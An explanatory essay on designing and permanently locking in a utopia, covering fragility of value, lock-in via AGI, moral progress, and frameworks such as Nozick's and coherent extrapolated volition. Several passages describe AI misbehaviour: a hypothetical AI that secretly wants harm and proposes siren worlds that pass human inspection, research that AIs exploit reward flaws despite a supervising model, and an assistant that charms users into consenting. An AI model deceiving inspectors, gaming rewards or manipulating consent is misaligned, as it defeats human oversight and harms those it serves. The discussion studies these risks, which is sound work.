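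But this average assumes that all three views attach the same importance to the gap between extinction and the best feasible future. Forethought thinks this assumption is absurd. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the universe humanity could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. The best feasible future was therefore much bigger than it had seemed, so someone using this method would have had to cut the unbounded view's influence on decisions of a known size to less than a billionth of what it had been.

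Other ways of comparing the views lead to different choices. Forethought compares a cautious option, which has a 90 percent chance of common-sense utopia, with a bold one, which has a 70 percent chance of eutopia, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of dystopia. One method strongly favors the cautious option, another narrowly favors it, and a third strongly favors the bold one. So even someone who knew exactly what a utopia had got wrong might not know how much it mattered.

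### Typical faces and highest scores

In the examples from *Value is Fragile*, a mind lacks one value completely. In 2019, the researcher Katja Grace doubted that real mistakes would look like this. Someone describing a good future might forget to mention consciousness, just as someone describing a face might forget to mention nostrils. But machines had learned to produce convincing faces from examples rather than from descriptions, and what they learned was imperfect but included nostrils. Grace thought that values learned in a similar way might also be slightly wrong yet good enough to produce a future we would recognize as a wondrous utopia.

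Critics replied that producing a typical face is much easier than finding the image that scores highest as a face. If you search for the image that an object-recognition program scores highest for a particular object, you often get a strange pattern that looks nothing like that object. Someone who wants the best possible world is likewise searching for the highest score.

Defenders of Grace's comparison can answer that nobody makes pictures of faces by that kind of search, and that a planner could also stick to plans resembling ones we already know to be good. This would be safer, but the best futures may not resemble anything we know. People are also very good at telling whether a picture shows a face, while their trouble with imagined utopias suggests that they are much worse at recognizing a good world.

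Carlsmith explains why searching harder can make a small mistake worse. A slightly wrong rule for ranking worlds may agree with the right rule about nearly every world we are familiar with. But an extreme search covers a far larger range of worlds, where the two rules may disagree. The world that scores highest on the slightly wrong rule may be no better, by the right rule, than one picked at random. Carlsmith says this argument isn't airtight, and that someone still needs to explain when and why the two rules would disagree.

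*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies how small a mistake can be and still lead to the worst outcome. In one example, an AI controls a railroad junction with four possible settings. People rate the setting that lets both trains go straight at 0.9, the two that slow down one of the trains at 0.7 and 0.4, and the one that causes a crash at 0. The AI gives the three safe settings the same ratings as people do but rates the crash at 1. Its ratings are correct for 75 percent of the settings, but if it is good at bringing about the outcome it rates highest, it will cause a crash. Similarly, an AI choosing among a million worlds could rate 999,999 of them correctly and still choose the worst.

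They also prove that the more worlds people consider perfect, the larger an AI's mistakes have to be before it is certain to bring about the worst world. So in this model, less demanding values are less fragile. If people gave a thousand worlds the top rating, the AI would have to be wrong about at least 1,001 worlds, assuming that people don't rate all the other worlds the same.

Their result about trade-offs is more relevant to designing a utopia, because it applies even when the AI's values leave nothing out. Suppose an AI cares about everything people care about and always prefers more of each good, but gives the goods the wrong weights. It will reach a point where no good can increase without another decreasing. But people may like some of these points much less than others, and for each one, some set of mistaken weights would lead the AI there. An AI running a restaurant, for example,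 might care about both the number of meals and the satisfaction of customers, and still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible.

A utopia can lose half or all of its possible value even if its designer doesn't leave out any goods. Suppose it has to divide one unit of effort between friendship and knowledge, in shares f and k. A designer who thinks the value of the result is f + 2k will put everything into knowledge. If the true value is 2f + k, the utopia is worth 1 when it could have been worth 2. If the true value is f × k, the utopia is worth nothing, though an even split would have been worth 0.25.

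Cross and colleagues say they have shown only that disastrous mistakes are possible, not that they are likely. To estimate the probability, we would have to know which mistakes designers or training methods tend to make. Some of the mistakes in the proofs are contrived. In one, the mistaken rule matches the right one almost everywhere but has a very thin spike at the worst possible world.

One possible remedy is to search less hard, for instance by choosing at random from the top 1 percent of a million designs. If one terrible design had received the highest score, the chance of choosing it would fall from certainty to 1 in 10,000. The result would usually be somewhat worse than the best design. In the five-feature model, the futures in the top 1 percent are worth at least 0.28, compared with 0.48 at the 99.9th percentile. That loss seems worth accepting if nobody can be sure that the scores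 are right.

If AI can learn values from examples, perhaps nobody needs to write them down. Developers already train many AIs on people's rankings of responses, which Cross and colleagues say gives the AIs a partial encoding of human values. This makes the length of a full description less of an obstacle. But an AI could know what people value without acting on it. Cross and colleagues cite 2025 research by Baker and colleagues as evidence that AIs can exploit flaws in their training rewards even when a well-behaved model supervises them. Their own 2026 result about trade-offs also applies to learned values, since an AI could learn everything people care about and still get the balance wrong. Rankings are also limited to what people have been shown, and nobody has yet been shown a utopia.

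### Would other people's utopias be worthless too?

If slightly different values lead to worthless futures, the differences between people's values should be a problem too. Carlsmith notes that his friends who approve of experience machines would, on Yudkowsky's account, destroy nearly all value if they shaped the whole future. Even two hedonists might want slightly different kinds of pleasure and regard each other's ideal universes as a waste.

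Scott Alexander compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the city and then go in opposite directions. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that we should give to charity and not steal from the poor. Taken to extremes, though, utilitarianism might mean filling the universe with rats on heroin, and religious morality might mean spending all our time in giant jeweled cubes singing hymns.

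Carlsmith follows this reasoning to the point where you couldn't trust even yourself, because you might read a book or fall in love and come to value slightly different things. He doesn't accept that conclusion, and thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than fill it with paperclips. One way to avoid the conclusion is to suppose that people's values would converge with enough reflection, but he considers this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

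He puts more weight on the argument's assumption that one agent has complete power and pursues its goals as hard as possible. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because no one has that much power. Your neighbor's ideal universe might horrify you, but that does you little harm while your neighbor controls only a house and a garden. A reader of Carlsmith's essay added that if sharing the world with people whose values differ from ours were bad for us, ordinary population growth would be too, and it doesn't seem to be.

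## Could it ever be safe to make a utopia permanent?

A neighbor with terrible ideas about the ideal universe does little harm, partly because the neighbor will die and the next owner of the house will have other ideas. Death has also limited rulers who wanted permanence. Mary I had Protestants burned and ordered everyone in England to attend Catholic Mass, but a few years later she was dead and Mass was illegal under her successor, Elizabeth I. Laws designed to be hard to repeal have not always lasted either. The United States banned alcohol in its Constitution, where only a supermajority could remove the ban, and repealed it in 1933 after less than 14 years in force.

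Nobody in the Middle Ages could keep their way of life exactly as they wanted it, but a ruler could sometimes destroy a rival one with lasting effect. As Forethought recounts, Pope Innocent III began a crusade in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them in twenty years, and by 1350 Catharism had vanished from Europe.

### How a society could stop changing

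Forethought argues that centuries of upheaval don't guarantee more of it. A roulette ball moves wildly while the wheel spins, but it always ends up in one slot. Forethought's main example comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, and depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Suppose one government dominates the world and wants its constitution to last forever. It could proceed as follows:

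1. Build an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. Put that AGI in charge of the police and the army, or make every armed robot obey the constitution.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. As the AGIs in charge learn and change, reload the original now and then to check that they still have the same goal.

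Forethought compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Two rival countries could bind themselves to a treaty in a similar way if each could inspect the other's AIs.

A ruler might also never die. Forethought imagines Stalin copying his mind into a computer in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with further copies. Values could outlast their owners if parents could choose their children's preferences. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, children designed to share their parents' values would end it, even in a free country. People might also edit their own minds. A zealot could choose to be certain of a religion whatever the evidence, or adopt a preference that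 protects itself, such as a desire both to obey a teacher and to keep that desire.

At the same time, the shocks that used to upset rulers' plans might stop. A society that had discovered nearly everything would face no disruptive inventions, and a world government would have no foreign rivals. If star systems were much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely.

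The people in charge wouldn't need all of this at the start. A government that could hold power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be, mostly through causes other than human extinction or AI takeover.

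That estimate is a personal judgment. The first step of the constitutional plan is the hardest, because nobody yet knows how to give an AGI a precise goal and be sure it has that goal. A failed attempt could be as permanent as a successful one. Even if the plan worked, reloading the original AGI would preserve whatever the founders overlooked along with their principles.

### What history suggests about our own mistakes

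*The goal should be to cause the future to be great* asks readers who see no harm in a modern society locking in its values to imagine that the Romans had done so 2,000 years ago. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Evan Williams (2015) notes that the Romans thought themselves civilized because, unlike the barbarians, they had abolished human sacrifice. This was progress, but they went on crucifying people and keeping slaves.

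Evan Williams argues that almost every society has had serious moral blind spots, and that ours probably does too because we are in much the same position. He grants that some generation might be the first to get everything right. But he thinks its parents will most likely have got nearly everything right, whereas his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

He also has an argument that doesn't rely on history. Suppose you are 95 percent sure, for each of 15 independent practices such as our prisons and abortion law, that it is not a moral catastrophe. The chance that you are right about all of them is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 percent. He calls this estimate conservative because some of the possible mistakes exclude each other. For example, we can't be punishing criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 mistakes excluded each other, the chance would fall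 to 25 percent. But if they all had a single cause, such as ignoring whoever can't vote, it could be as high as 95 percent, so the arithmetic is sound but doesn't settle how worried to be.

Slaves could see what was wrong with slavery, although people often say that past societies could not. If a society had fixed its values in an age of slavery, it would have fixed the values of the people who were free to write them down. Any group that locked in a utopia today would risk doing the same.

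### Does the induction work?

Moral history is a reason to wait only if it suggests both that we are probably wrong about something important and that later people would probably do better. In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel distinguishes two theories that bear on these claims. He imagines that a culture's values vary along 26 scales, each from −1 to +1. The arc-of-history theory holds that they drift slowly and unevenly toward the correct settings, while the random-walk theory holds that they change at random.

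A random walk in values would look like progress to the people at the end of it. Suppose a value moves one step up or down at random each century, and ignore the ends of the scale. The squared distance between our position and that of people in the past is then, on average, 20 for people 20 centuries ago, 10 for people 10 centuries ago, and 1 for people one century ago. Looking back, we would see people getting steadily closer to our own view, as the Romans would have when they looked back, although the changes had no direction. The distance grows at the same rate into the future, so people 20 centuries from now will on average be as far from us as the Romans were.

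If values wander like this and there are correct ones, we have no more reason than the Romans to think we have found them. That supports the first claim but not the second, since our descendants won't have found them either. If there are no correct values beyond what people care about, calling the Romans wrong may mean only that their values differed from ours, and their example gives us little reason to doubt our own. Waiting could then mean letting people who want something else decide the future. Only the arc-of-history theory supports both claims.

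Schwitzgebel suggests a way to test whether values follow an arc or a random walk. If they follow an arc, cultures that start near certain values should stay there, and cultures that start far away should gradually approach them. If they follow a random walk, no value should be hard to leave, and different cultures should drift in different directions. He would want centuries or millennia of data from many cultures, which nobody has collected.

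Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analyzed a much shorter record, surveys of 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Countries' answers became less alike on 27 of the 40 questions, which is evidence against the idea that all cultures are quickly approaching the same values. The spread between countries' views on whether homosexuality is justifiable grew by 141 percent. Between the first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39 to 18 percent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 percent in Pakistan.

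This rules out the idea that trade and television quickly make everyone agree, but it doesn't show that values follow a random walk. On the seven questions where countries diverged most, average answers in Europe, Oceania and the Americas moved toward individual freedom, while those in Asia and Africa stayed about the same. All these countries could be on the same arc, with some having started earlier. Views on obedience in Australia and Pakistan fit a random walk better, because they moved in opposite directions. Four decades is also too short a time to tell a long trend from a temporary one. A reader of Schwitzgebel's post pointed out that a random walk with momentum, in which each step makes another in the same direction more likely, would look like an arc for a long time.

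Even if history has a real arc, it needn't be a moral one. Another reader, Mike McNally, proposed that the norms that win out are those that make a society strong with the technology it has. Slavery was profitable when muscles supplied most of the energy, but modern economies need large educated populations, so societies that widened education and rights did better. McNally found this encouraging and thought it would still hold if AI took over intellectual work. But if rich countries came to respect their citizens because they needed skilled workers, the pressure to respect them could disappear once machines had the skills.

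Still, some changes count as improvements whichever theory is true. Evan Williams mentions antisemites who believed that all Jews belonged to a conspiracy to overthrow civilization. They were wrong about a fact, which we can say without assuming that our values are better than theirs. As long as people keep discovering facts, such as which animals can suffer, later generations should make fewer such mistakes. So moral history gives us a good reason to doubt that our values are ready to be made permanent, but a weaker reason to expect that waiting will make them much better.

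### Would we notice a terrible utopia?

Even a very careful inspection of a utopia before making it permanent might not catch the mistakes, as a thought experiment suggests. Imagine an AI that secretly wants to do harm but can act only by proposing future worlds. We inspect each proposal, and the AI builds whichever one we approve. It will look for a siren world, which passes every test we think of but contains as much misery as possible wherever our tests don't reach. Such a world might seem strange at first, but as we studied it we might learn things about happiness that we had never put into words, and each doubt we resolved would give us another reason to trust it.

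The problem doesn't require an evil AI. If siren worlds are possible, anyone who searches all possible worlds for the one that scores highest on inspection will come across them. They will also come across worlds that hide nothing terrible but where everything is arranged to impress inspectors. Happy people don't spend all day announcing their happiness in case someone is watching, so a world full of puppets that did might score higher than a world of happy people.

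Good worlds plausibly far outnumber siren worlds, because being happy is easier than faking it while miserable. But in a large enough search, how common each kind of world is matters less than how high it scores. Suppose that one world in a million is excellent, one in a trillion is a siren world, and siren worlds score highest. If you inspect ten million worlds at random, you should find about ten excellent ones, and your chance of finding a siren world is about 1 in 100,000. If you inspect a thousand trillion, you should find about a thousand siren worlds, and the highest-scoring world will be one of them.

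This is a reason to keep the search small. If people considered only the futures that could result from 25 yes-or-no decisions, they would have about 33 million (2²⁵) to choose from. They would probably be safe from siren worlds as long as none of the options came from someone trying to pass the inspection, but a movement that wants its utopia made permanent is trying to pass it.

Simple values would give only limited protection. An inspector who valued only pleasure would have just one thing to measure, but would have to measure it in every mind, and a being can appear happy without feeling any pleasure.

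Stuart Armstrong, who studies AI safety, takes the worry further in *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* He asks whether a world could be terrible in a way that nobody could explain to us. It seems possible, because there are only so many things anyone could explain to us, and fewer still without changing our values. He asks doubtful readers to imagine sitting through a ten-year lecture and coming out with the same values. There is no reason to think that all the worlds nobody could explain to us in this way are good.

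But Armstrong thinks a trustworthy adviser who understood such a world could always give us a useful summary. Our values come from us, so if a world violates them, the adviser should be able to tell us roughly which value it violates and how we came to have that value. If even a rough explanation were impossible, Armstrong doubts that the world could violate our values.

One reader replied that people can know a painting is bad without being able to say why. Another thought looking for suffering would be easier than working out everything people value, since a world with content but shallow residents would be disappointing but not hellish. Armstrong answered that suffering might be impossible to find if something much smarter than us had hidden it.

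His argument is persuasive if value depends on our attitudes. If it doesn't, a world could be terrible because of some moral fact we can't grasp, and no summary would help. The argument also depends on having an adviser we can trust, and anyone who can check whether an adviser is trustworthy has already solved much of the problem of checking the utopia.

### Can a fixed description of our values keep up?

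A description of our values that passed every test today might later become inaccurate. In *The Specification Trap* (first published in December 2025), Spizzirri (2026) argues that this will happen to any fixed statement of values given to a powerful AI. The paper combines three problems. Facts about what people choose don't settle what they ought to choose. Human values conflict and have no common measure, as Isaiah Berlin thought. And a powerful AI changes the world so much that the words in its instructions come to mean something else.

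The paper's example of the last problem is consent. Suppose people tell an AI assistant never to do anything important without the user's consent, meaning that the user has to say yes. The assistant then becomes so good at winning people's trust that they say yes to things they would once have refused. It is still following its instructions, but "consent" could now mean either saying yes or deciding freely, which the people who wrote the instructions had no need to distinguish.

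Spizzirri objects to a written statement of values only when it stops responding to the process it governs. Regular updates help, but Spizzirri compares each new version to a fresher snapshot, which is just as unresponsive until the next update. Spizzirri leaves open whether anyone could build a system that does better.

Only the third problem is an argument against permanence. If facts can't settle what people ought to want, they won't settle it for our descendants either. If liberty and equality have no common measure, an open society has to choose between them without one, just as a closed society does. A hedonist would also reject Berlin's view. But the example of consent should worry anyone who wants to make a utopia permanent, including a hedonist, because technology that creates new kinds of mind could make it unclear what counts as pleasure.

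The third problem also affects some rules more than others. Spizzirri accepts fixed instructions for AI tools that do one narrow job under supervision, since such tools don't change the world their instructions describe. A permanent society would keep changing its world unless its founders also locked in its technology.

### When is it worth waiting?

A small model shows how these arguments fit together. Suppose that if we lock in a utopia now, it has a probability p of being a good one. If we wait, we learn more and the probability rises to q, but there is a risk d that we lose the chance altogether, perhaps because humanity dies out. Count a good outcome as 1 and anything else as 0. Waiting is better if:

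(1 − d)q > p

With p = 0.3 and q = 0.6, waiting is better as long as d is below 0.5. If waiting would raise the probability only to 0.35, d must be below about 0.14 for waiting to be better. If values drift away from what is good, so that q is lower than p, waiting is never better. In this model, the good outcome after waiting could also be a society that nobody ever locks in.

The length of the wait matters too. If each decade brings a 5 percent risk of losing the chance, the total risk is about 40 percent after a century and 64 percent after two. At that rate, waiting for p to double would be worthwhile only if it took less than about 135 years.

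The model doesn't correct for overconfidence. Slaveholders who were 90 percent sure of their values, and expected to be 95 percent sure after further study, would have delayed making their utopia permanent only if the risk of losing the chance was below about 5 percent. Moral history is most useful as a reason to lower p.

So far, the worst outcome has been worth 0, the same as extinction. Now suppose a locked-in utopia could turn out to be a hell. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) suggests giving bads such as suffering about 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods such as happiness, so let a hell be worth −5. Suppose the chance of a hell is 5 percent if we lock in now and 2 percent if we wait and can still lock in later. Locking in now is then worth 0.3 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.05, and locking in after a successful wait is worth 0.6 − 0.02 × 5 = 0.5.

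| What could go wrong | Value of locking in now | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if d is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hell is possible | 0.30 | 0.6(1 − d) | 0.50 |
| Our own utopia could be a hell, and losing the chance means extinction | 0.05 | 0.5(1 − d) | 0.90 |
| Our own utopia could be a hell, and losing the chance means a regime that has a 20 percent chance of being one | 0.05 | 0.5(1 − d) − d | 0.30 |

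The possibility of hell can therefore support either waiting or locking in now. If the main danger is a terrible hidden flaw in our own design, we should wait even at a high risk of extinction. If hell were worth −10 instead of −5, locking in now would have negative value in the second row, and we should wait whatever the risk. But if the main danger is that someone worse will take over while we hesitate, the case for locking in now is stronger than it would be if hell were impossible. All these numbers are invented. People who disagree about permanence may disagree mainly about which row describes our situation.

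MacAskill thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures would be like, and that committing to one vision today "would be a great mistake". In terms of the model, he thinks p is very low for any particular utopia. That is a good reason not to make a complete design permanent, but we may be much more confident in a single rule.

### The case for fixing something

Some people fear value drift, a gradual change in a society's values that earlier members would reject. If values change at random, the future will probably look worse by our current values the longer the drift continues. Drift could also be systematic, because the opinions that spread in a large society may be those that sound good or feel good to express, whether or not they help anyone live well. People who care about their values therefore have a reason to protect them from drift.

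A society that refuses to lock in any of its values also leaves them exposed to people with fewer scruples. Forethought notes that leaving your values open to change can seem reckless if a fascist regime might take over later, but adds that a fascist could make the same argument against letting communism or liberal democracy win. Since any side can use this argument, it doesn't favor good values. If all sides find it convincing, they will race to lock in their own values first, and each will have less time to find out whether its values are right.

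The argument is more convincing for a ban on slavery or torture. Few people today think they might learn that slavery was acceptable after all. The main danger is that later people will bring it back because it pays, or because they have stopped caring about the victims. We can compare this danger with the danger of a mistaken ban. Let r be the chance that later people would wrongly repeal the ban, and R the harm if they did. Let e be the chance that the ban turns out to need changing, and E the harm of being stuck with it. Making the ban permanent is better than leaving it open to repeal if:

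rR > eE

For the worst kinds of torture, R is enormous and e seems very small, so a permanent ban looks reasonable even if repeal is unlikely. The American ban on alcohol had a high e and a modest R. Evan Williams finds it astonishing that Congress put the ban into the Constitution instead of giving itself the power to ban alcohol by ordinary law. Later legislators would know much more about the ban's effects and still couldn't end it without a supermajority.

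### Could we fix the prohibitions and leave the ideals open?

One evil can be enough to make a world terrible, while a wonderful world may need many goods at once. It therefore seems natural to make a few prohibitions permanent and let each generation choose its own ideals. A society can ban torture without knowing what the best life is. The ban also leaves room for people with very different ideas of utopia, who mostly agree about what they would refuse.

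But preventing a simple hell would leave other kinds of hell possible. In the example of ten conditions for a good world, a permanent ban on severe pain would still leave 511 bad worlds and only one good one. Many of those 511 would be far better than a world of agony, so the ban may do a great deal of good. However, a society could still lose freedom, friendship or truth, and it might become less watchful about such losses after banning the most obvious evil.

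A permanent prohibition can also be wrong, because it can block reform. In 1861, Congress tried to keep the Southern states in the Union by passing the Corwin Amendment, which would have barred the federal government from abolishing slavery and barred any later amendment on the subject. Too few states ratified it. As Evan Williams says, even supporters of slavery should have recognized that they might be wrong and that the measure would be impossible to undo.

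Four years later, the states ratified a different Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery "except as a punishment for crime". Many Americans now consider that exception a serious mistake. People can be right that something is evil and still draft a bad rule against it, and making this amendment impossible to change would have made the exception permanent along with the ban.

New technology would make drafting harder. A ban on slavery might define it as forcing people to work. The ban would then not cover beings designed to love serving, just as the rule about consent did not cover assistants that charm people into agreeing. It might also be unclear whether such beings count as people. If the ban covered only humans, a society could keep trillions of digital slaves without breaking it.

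A prohibition can also be too broad. Even a seemingly safe rule such as "Nobody may ever be in severe pain" could rule out mountaineering, and perhaps grief. It would also allow a world with no people in it. Adding exceptions for freely chosen risks would again require deciding what counts as a free choice, and each exception would need the kind of judgment that a permanent rule was supposed to replace.

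Narrow rules avoid some of these problems. For example, the rule "Nobody may inflict extreme pain on a person who is begging them to stop" is hard to misuse and leaves almost everything else open, though it would need an exception for a surgeon operating in an emergency without anesthetic. But it covers only a small part of what makes slavery or torture wrong, so it would prevent less than a broader rule. A designer therefore has to choose between a rule that is very likely to be right forever and one that covers most of the evil.

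Evan Williams recommends a different safeguard for laws in general, letting them expire unless people who have lived under them vote to keep them. That would have suited the ban on alcohol, but it suits a ban on slavery much less well, because a society that had stopped caring about the victims could bring slavery back just by failing to vote. For a ban like that, it seems better to make repeal very difficult but still possible, with a long delay and several separate votes. This gives up some protection against drift so that the wording can still be corrected.

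Enforcement may be the most serious problem. A law that says it is permanent can fail like any other law. To ensure that nobody was ever tortured, even in a simulation on a private computer, an authority would need to inspect every computer and overpower every government, and it would have to be impossible to remove. An authority that powerful could also add other permanent rules. Forethought warns that a world which committed itself only to minimal moral norms could be drawn into locking in much more.

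## Does a framework that leaves the choice open escape the problem?

Several writers have tried to avoid the dangers of a permanent design by proposing arrangements that don't aim at any particular utopia. For instance, people might move freely between many different societies, or put off choosing a utopia until they know more.

### A utopia made of utopias

The philosopher Robert Nozick made a proposal of this kind at the end of the book that introduced his experience machine. As Essential Scholars (2023) recounts, he lists Elizabeth Taylor, Socrates, Frank Sinatra, Buddha and dozens of others, adds "you, and your parents", and asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. A society for these people would have to be rural or urban, luxurious or austere, religious or not, and Nozick finds it incredible that one set of answers would suit everyone. He concludes that utopia should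 consist of many communities, which people can join, change and leave.

People could differ this much even if each of them wanted something simple, so the argument doesn't depend on complex values. Nozick has another argument that does. Even if one kind of society were best for everyone, he thinks people and their relationships are so complicated that nobody could work out what it was by thinking alone. He invites readers to picture cavemen designing the best society for all time. He thinks it would be better to let people try many communities, abandon the bad ones and copy the good ones. This takes less knowledge than designing a society, because people can recognize a bad community without knowing how to design a good one.

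To work out what such communities would be like, Nozick imagines that you can create any world you want, including its inhabitants. The inhabitants have the same power, so any of them can leave for a world of their own. A world is stable if everyone stays because they can't imagine a lasting world they would rather live in. Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) points out that this makes the inhabitants' own judgment the test of a utopia. A hedonist might therefore think a stable world is a poor one because its inhabitants are mistaken about what is good.

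You couldn't be a tyrant in a stable world, because your subjects would create a copy of it without you. Suppose ten people together produce 100 units of goods a year, and nine of them could produce 90 without the founder. If the founder takes 30, the other nine have only 70 to share and would do better on their own. The most the founder can keep is 10. More generally, if v is what a group can produce:

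one member's share ≤ v(everyone) − v(everyone else)

Nozick expects worlds to compete for members until each person's share reaches this limit, unless everyone in a world agrees on some other rule, such as equal shares.

In Nozick's model, you could otherwise create slaves who wanted nothing more than to live in your world and would never leave, so he adds a rule against giving people such wishes. But Forethought thinks real rulers might one day make a society permanent in this way, by choosing what the next generation wants, so the model leaves out one of the main dangers.

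There might also be no stable worlds. Bader notes in *The framework for utopia* that stable worlds can exist only if there is an upper limit to how good worlds can get. People who find a new complaint about every utopia might never reach that limit, and would then keep moving between worlds.

In the real world, communities would take the place of imagined worlds. Nozick wants a minimal state to protect people from force, theft and fraud, and to make sure they can leave their community. Within those limits, each community could make its own rules, so a commune could require its members to share their earnings. But nobody can create generous neighbors, and no community has to admit a person who would take more than they give. Someone who needed constant care might be free to leave their community but find no other that would admit them.

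Bader also warns that people may stay in a real community because someone forces them to, or because moving is too burdensome. If another community would be better for you by 15 units but the move itself would make you worse off by 20, you will stay, but that doesn't show that you live in a utopia. Nozick admits that leaving is hard for people who have put down roots in a community that then changes. He suggests that before joining, they could insist on a contract that promises them compensation.

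### Waiting until people know more

Nozick's communities would start experimenting at once. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have instead promoted a "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then debate what the best society is before doing anything irreversible.

MacAskill now uses a broader idea, viatopia, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines as a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. The long reflection is one form it could take. A teenager who doesn't know what to do in life can still see that an education will keep their options open. MacAskill thinks people can similarly see that a society needs scientific knowledge, material abundance, ways to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe, whatever it ends up aiming for. It should also keep many futures possible and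 organize its debates so that better arguments win over time.

He contrasts this with solving the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks that won't be enough once AI far exceeds human abilities, because people will then face many huge problems at once. For example, they will have to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to give themselves time to become wiser.

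But people who disagree about what is best may also disagree about which society is on track to reach it. If a long and careful debate led steadily away from hedonism, a hedonist might conclude that the debate had gone wrong. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected more bluntly that if "we" were able to have a productive discussion about where to go, we would have had it by now. That conclusion seems premature, because nobody has yet tried under the conditions MacAskill describes, with plenty of time and little danger.

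Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives better reasons to doubt that reflection would end in agreement. It compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who each walk 10 meters from the same spot can't be more than 20 meters apart, but after 100 miles they could be 200 miles apart. People may agree as much as they do now only because they have reflected so little.

Many people also wouldn't want to act on what they would believe after reflection. You would probably still buy your partner a birthday present even if you suspected that years of ethical study would convince you that your partner's interests matter no more than a stranger's.

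In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", in which a powerful AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and would act on those wishes where they coincided. Nobody would have to write down human values in advance, so the proposal could work whether those values are simple or complex.

Someone would still have to decide whose wishes to start from and what counts as thinking better, including how far a person should trust an intuition that conflicts with a neat theory. Forethought argues that if there are no objective moral facts, there is unlikely to be an objectively correct way to settle such questions. Two people could then reflect in different ways and reach very different conclusions without either making a mistake. If that happened often, the AI would have few shared wishes to act on.

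Even your own improved wishes might not seem like yours. *Stratified Utopia*, an essay from October 2025, quotes an example in which Joe Carlsmith meets a vastly more intelligent version of himself. The other Carlsmith's ideal world is full of patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines, and he can explain its appeal only by saying that it's "kind of like happiness". The present Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but his other self says this would be a ridiculously serious mistake. If he defers to his other self, he accepts a utopia in which he can see nothing good.

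### Dividing the universe

People who never agree might still do well by trading. Forethought imagines that Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter. If Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering, both will think the world has improved. On a much larger scale, people who wanted common-sense utopia could have the Milky Way, and total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, could have all the other galaxies within reach. Each group would get a future close to the best possible by its own standards.

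*Stratified Utopia* develops this division in detail. People would use the resources near Earth to satisfy ordinary wishes, such as raising children and going to parties, and distant galaxies to satisfy stranger ones, such as maximizing total wellbeing. The innermost region would be much like our world, but without extreme poverty or factory farming. Farther out there would be people who live for centuries, then virtual worlds, then minds quite unlike ours. The outermost region might contain nobody, only matter arranged in whatever way turned out to be best.

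The essay uses a simple model to show why both sides would accept this. Suppose that, for ordinary wishes, all the nearby resources are worth 100 and all the distant ones are worth 1, and that these values are reversed for the stranger wishes.

| Division | Value for ordinary wishes | Value for stranger wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Half of everything each | 50 + 0.5 = 50.5 | 0.5 + 50 = 50.5 |
| Nearby resources for ordinary wishes, distant ones for stranger wishes | 100 | 100 |

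The essay puts the chance of something like this happening at only about 5 percent. It multiplies rough probabilities for four conditions:

- resources go to whatever use people value them for most (75 percent)
- both kinds of wishes have similar influence (50 percent)
- they continue to require different resources (45 percent)
- the division lasts (30 percent)

The result is 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.45 × 0.30 ≈ 0.05.

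One reader objected that some people's utopias are terrible by other people's standards. Someone who thinks wild nature is full of terrible suffering and someone who thinks life under AI management is a kind of torture can't both be happy with the same division. The author replied that people who worry about suffering in nature usually care about the whole universe, so what happens on Earth matters less to them than what happens in distant galaxies. But this strengthens the objection for some of them, because people who think suffering is bad wherever it happens won't accept it just because it is far away.

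The author also admitted that contested holy places are a problem. Some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish Temple in Jerusalem, while others would mourn if someone destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it.

Trade also achieves less when both sides want as much as possible of something very specific. Sometimes one use of resources can satisfy both sides, as when people who value bliss and people who value wisdom might create beings who have plenty of each. But Forethought points out that two groups who want the universe to worship different gods can't do this, though their values look very similar. Either group would probably gain more by trading with an environmentalist than with the other group.

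Bargaining also allows threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. By Bob's standards, the world gets worse whether he pays or not. Even a few threats that people carried out could do enormous damage. Suppose that 1 percent of all resources go into carrying out threats and the rest go to good uses, and that a unit of resources can do w times as much harm as good. The value of the future is then:

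0.99 − 0.01w

This falls to zero when w is 99. Forethought isn't sure that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that the system would last.

Still, the possibility of trade is a reason for hope. MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1 percent of what it could be. The arguments in *Convergence and Compromise* raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 percent.

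### What do these proposals lock in?

All of the proposals make some decisions early so that people can make others later.

| Proposal | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's framework | The right to leave, and a state that protects it | How each community lives | People choose where to apply, and communities choose whom to admit |
| Long reflection or viatopia | Safety and the conditions for debate | Which future to aim for | Whoever takes part in the debate |
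| Coherent extrapolated volition | Whose wishes count, and how to improve them | What the improved wishes will be | An AI, using the wishes of the people it starts from |
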